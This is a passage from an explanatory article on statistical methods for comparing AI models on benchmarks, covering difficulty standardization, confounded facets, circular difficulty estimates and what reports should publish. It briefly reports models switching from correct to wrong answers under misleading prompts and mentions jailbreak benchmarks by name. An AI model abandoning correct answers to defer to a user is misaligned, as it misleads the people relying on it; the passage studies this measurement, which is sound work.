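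On easy items, the models switched to the wrong answer 6.6% of the time in English and 16.1% in the Indian languages, a gap of 9.5 points. The gap was 9.6 points on medium items and about 17 on hard ones. Since it appears at every level, a different mix of easy, medium and hard items can't fully explain it. The figure for hard English items is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 13.9% to 41.7%. With only three levels, items at the same level may also still differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4 was an exception to the pattern in two languages, switching less often in Hindi (5.2%) and Telugu (5.9%) than in English (11.2%).

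Adjusting for the same difficulty levels would not properly correct the 14-point accuracy gap between English and Tamil, because those levels depend on how often other models fail. Suppose the two sets were perfect translations of each other and Tamil lowered every model's log-odds of success by 0.6. The other models would also fail more often in Tamil, so some items would move to a harder level. Comparing hard Tamil items with hard English ones would then remove much of the effect of language, even though language caused the whole gap. With translated items, a researcher can avoid this by measuring difficulty once, in English, and using that measurement for both versions.

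Counting only items that a model first answered correctly also means that each model is tested on a different set. It would be fairer to compare how easily two models switch answers on the items that both first answered correctly.

### What no correction can repair

If a cell is empty, its standardization weight would require dividing by zero. A regression may still produce an estimate. For example, if a benchmark has no easy physics items, the regression can be fitted under the assumption that the step from hard to easy is the same in physics as in law, but the benchmark has no items that could test this assumption. The reader can either restrict the comparison to difficulty bands that both domains share or find someone to write the missing items.

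Nested facets are just as hard to separate after the fact. In the split layout of the invented safety benchmark, role-play occurs only with fraud and encoding only with privacy, so an ordinary regression can't estimate separate effects for domain and attack, and statistical software will usually drop one of them. A Bayesian regression will estimate both, but the priors, not the data, determine how it divides the gap between fraud and privacy. If both effects have the same prior centered on zero, it assigns about half of the gap to each.

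Corrections can also fail if the difficulty estimates come from the models under comparison. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) studies how well models' assessments of themselves predict their performance. To adjust for difficulty when comparing categories of task, it includes each model's average accuracy on each task in a regression. That is reasonable because accuracy is not the outcome. If it were, the regression would be predicting accuracy from accuracy, and every difference between categories would disappear.

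Estimating difficulty from other models' answers avoids that circularity, but standardizing on those estimates hides any weakness that all the models share. Matching domains on a panel's scores has the same problem. Testing whether models are worse at physics requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from models, such as human solving time.

### What a benchmark report should publish

Readers can make these corrections only if developers publish more than average scores. The table lists the most useful information.

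| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every model's result on every item and attempt | Compare models item by item and fit regressions |
| Each item's category, format, source and difficulty | Standardize scores and match items |
| A code for items that share a passage, scenario or base request | Calculate clustered errors |
| The models, dates and method behind the difficulty estimates | Check whether the compared models influenced them |
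| The number of items in each cell and its share of the target distribution | Recalculate scores for a different target |

The results should include invalid responses and an explanation of how they were scored. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, 11.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to misleading prompts were invalid, compared with at most 0.2% for the other models. Dropping these responses scores Claude on fewer items than the other models, while counting them as wrong treats a formatting error or refusal as a mistake about the subject.

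Miller recommends reporting each score with its standard error and the number of items and clusters. For each pair of models, he recommends reporting the difference between their scores, the standard error and confidence interval of that difference, and the correlation between the scores. Few developers do this. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post, cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. Developers should also define the error bars they publish. The post notes that some have no label, so readers can't tell whether they show a standard error or a confidence interval, which is about twice as wide on each side.

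There is no settled standard for such reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft set of practices until March 31, 2026, and noted that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

Developers who keep their items private to prevent gaming can still publish each item's labels and results, which are enough for standardization, matching and regression. For a jailbreak benchmark, a table with coded names, such as "request 17" and "attack 3", would let outsiders check which attacks were paired with which requests and calculate clustered standard errors without seeing the prompts.
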